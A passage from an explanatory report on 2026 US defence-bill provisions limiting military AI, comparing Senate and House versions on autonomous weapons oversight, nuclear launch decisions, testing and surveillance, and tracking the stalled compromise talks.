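These limits are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year. The fiscal 2026 act already requires the Department to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI. Slotkin said in June that she expected her limits to be in the Senate committee's main text for 2027, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

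The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it mostly followed a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in charge of lethal force.

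The Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the weapon record how it selects targets. It would also write the Department's existing weapons reviews into law and create a store of data on failures and near misses. The near misses would be especially useful to researchers because they can reveal a weakness before it kills anyone.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons were "sufficiently robust to minimize failures". That wording sets no failure rate, and the director's office may struggle to do the work. It had already lost half its staff, and the Department's latest request would cut its budget by two-thirds, according to Liang.

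The Senate text would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The text is therefore weakest on surveillance, where legislation has the clearest advantage over research and contracts.

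The House version leaves more to the Department, which would have to update its directive and consider many of the same issues. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the House committee's version also included a framework for deploying AI models quickly.

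The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason, so the delay is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have.

Staff of the two armed services committees then began negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The talks were still going on when Huber (2026) wrote about them on 28 November in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, and neither chamber's limits on military AI had become law.

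If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig reports that Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee. He could then add the limits he helped draft to the next bill, although President Trump could still veto it.
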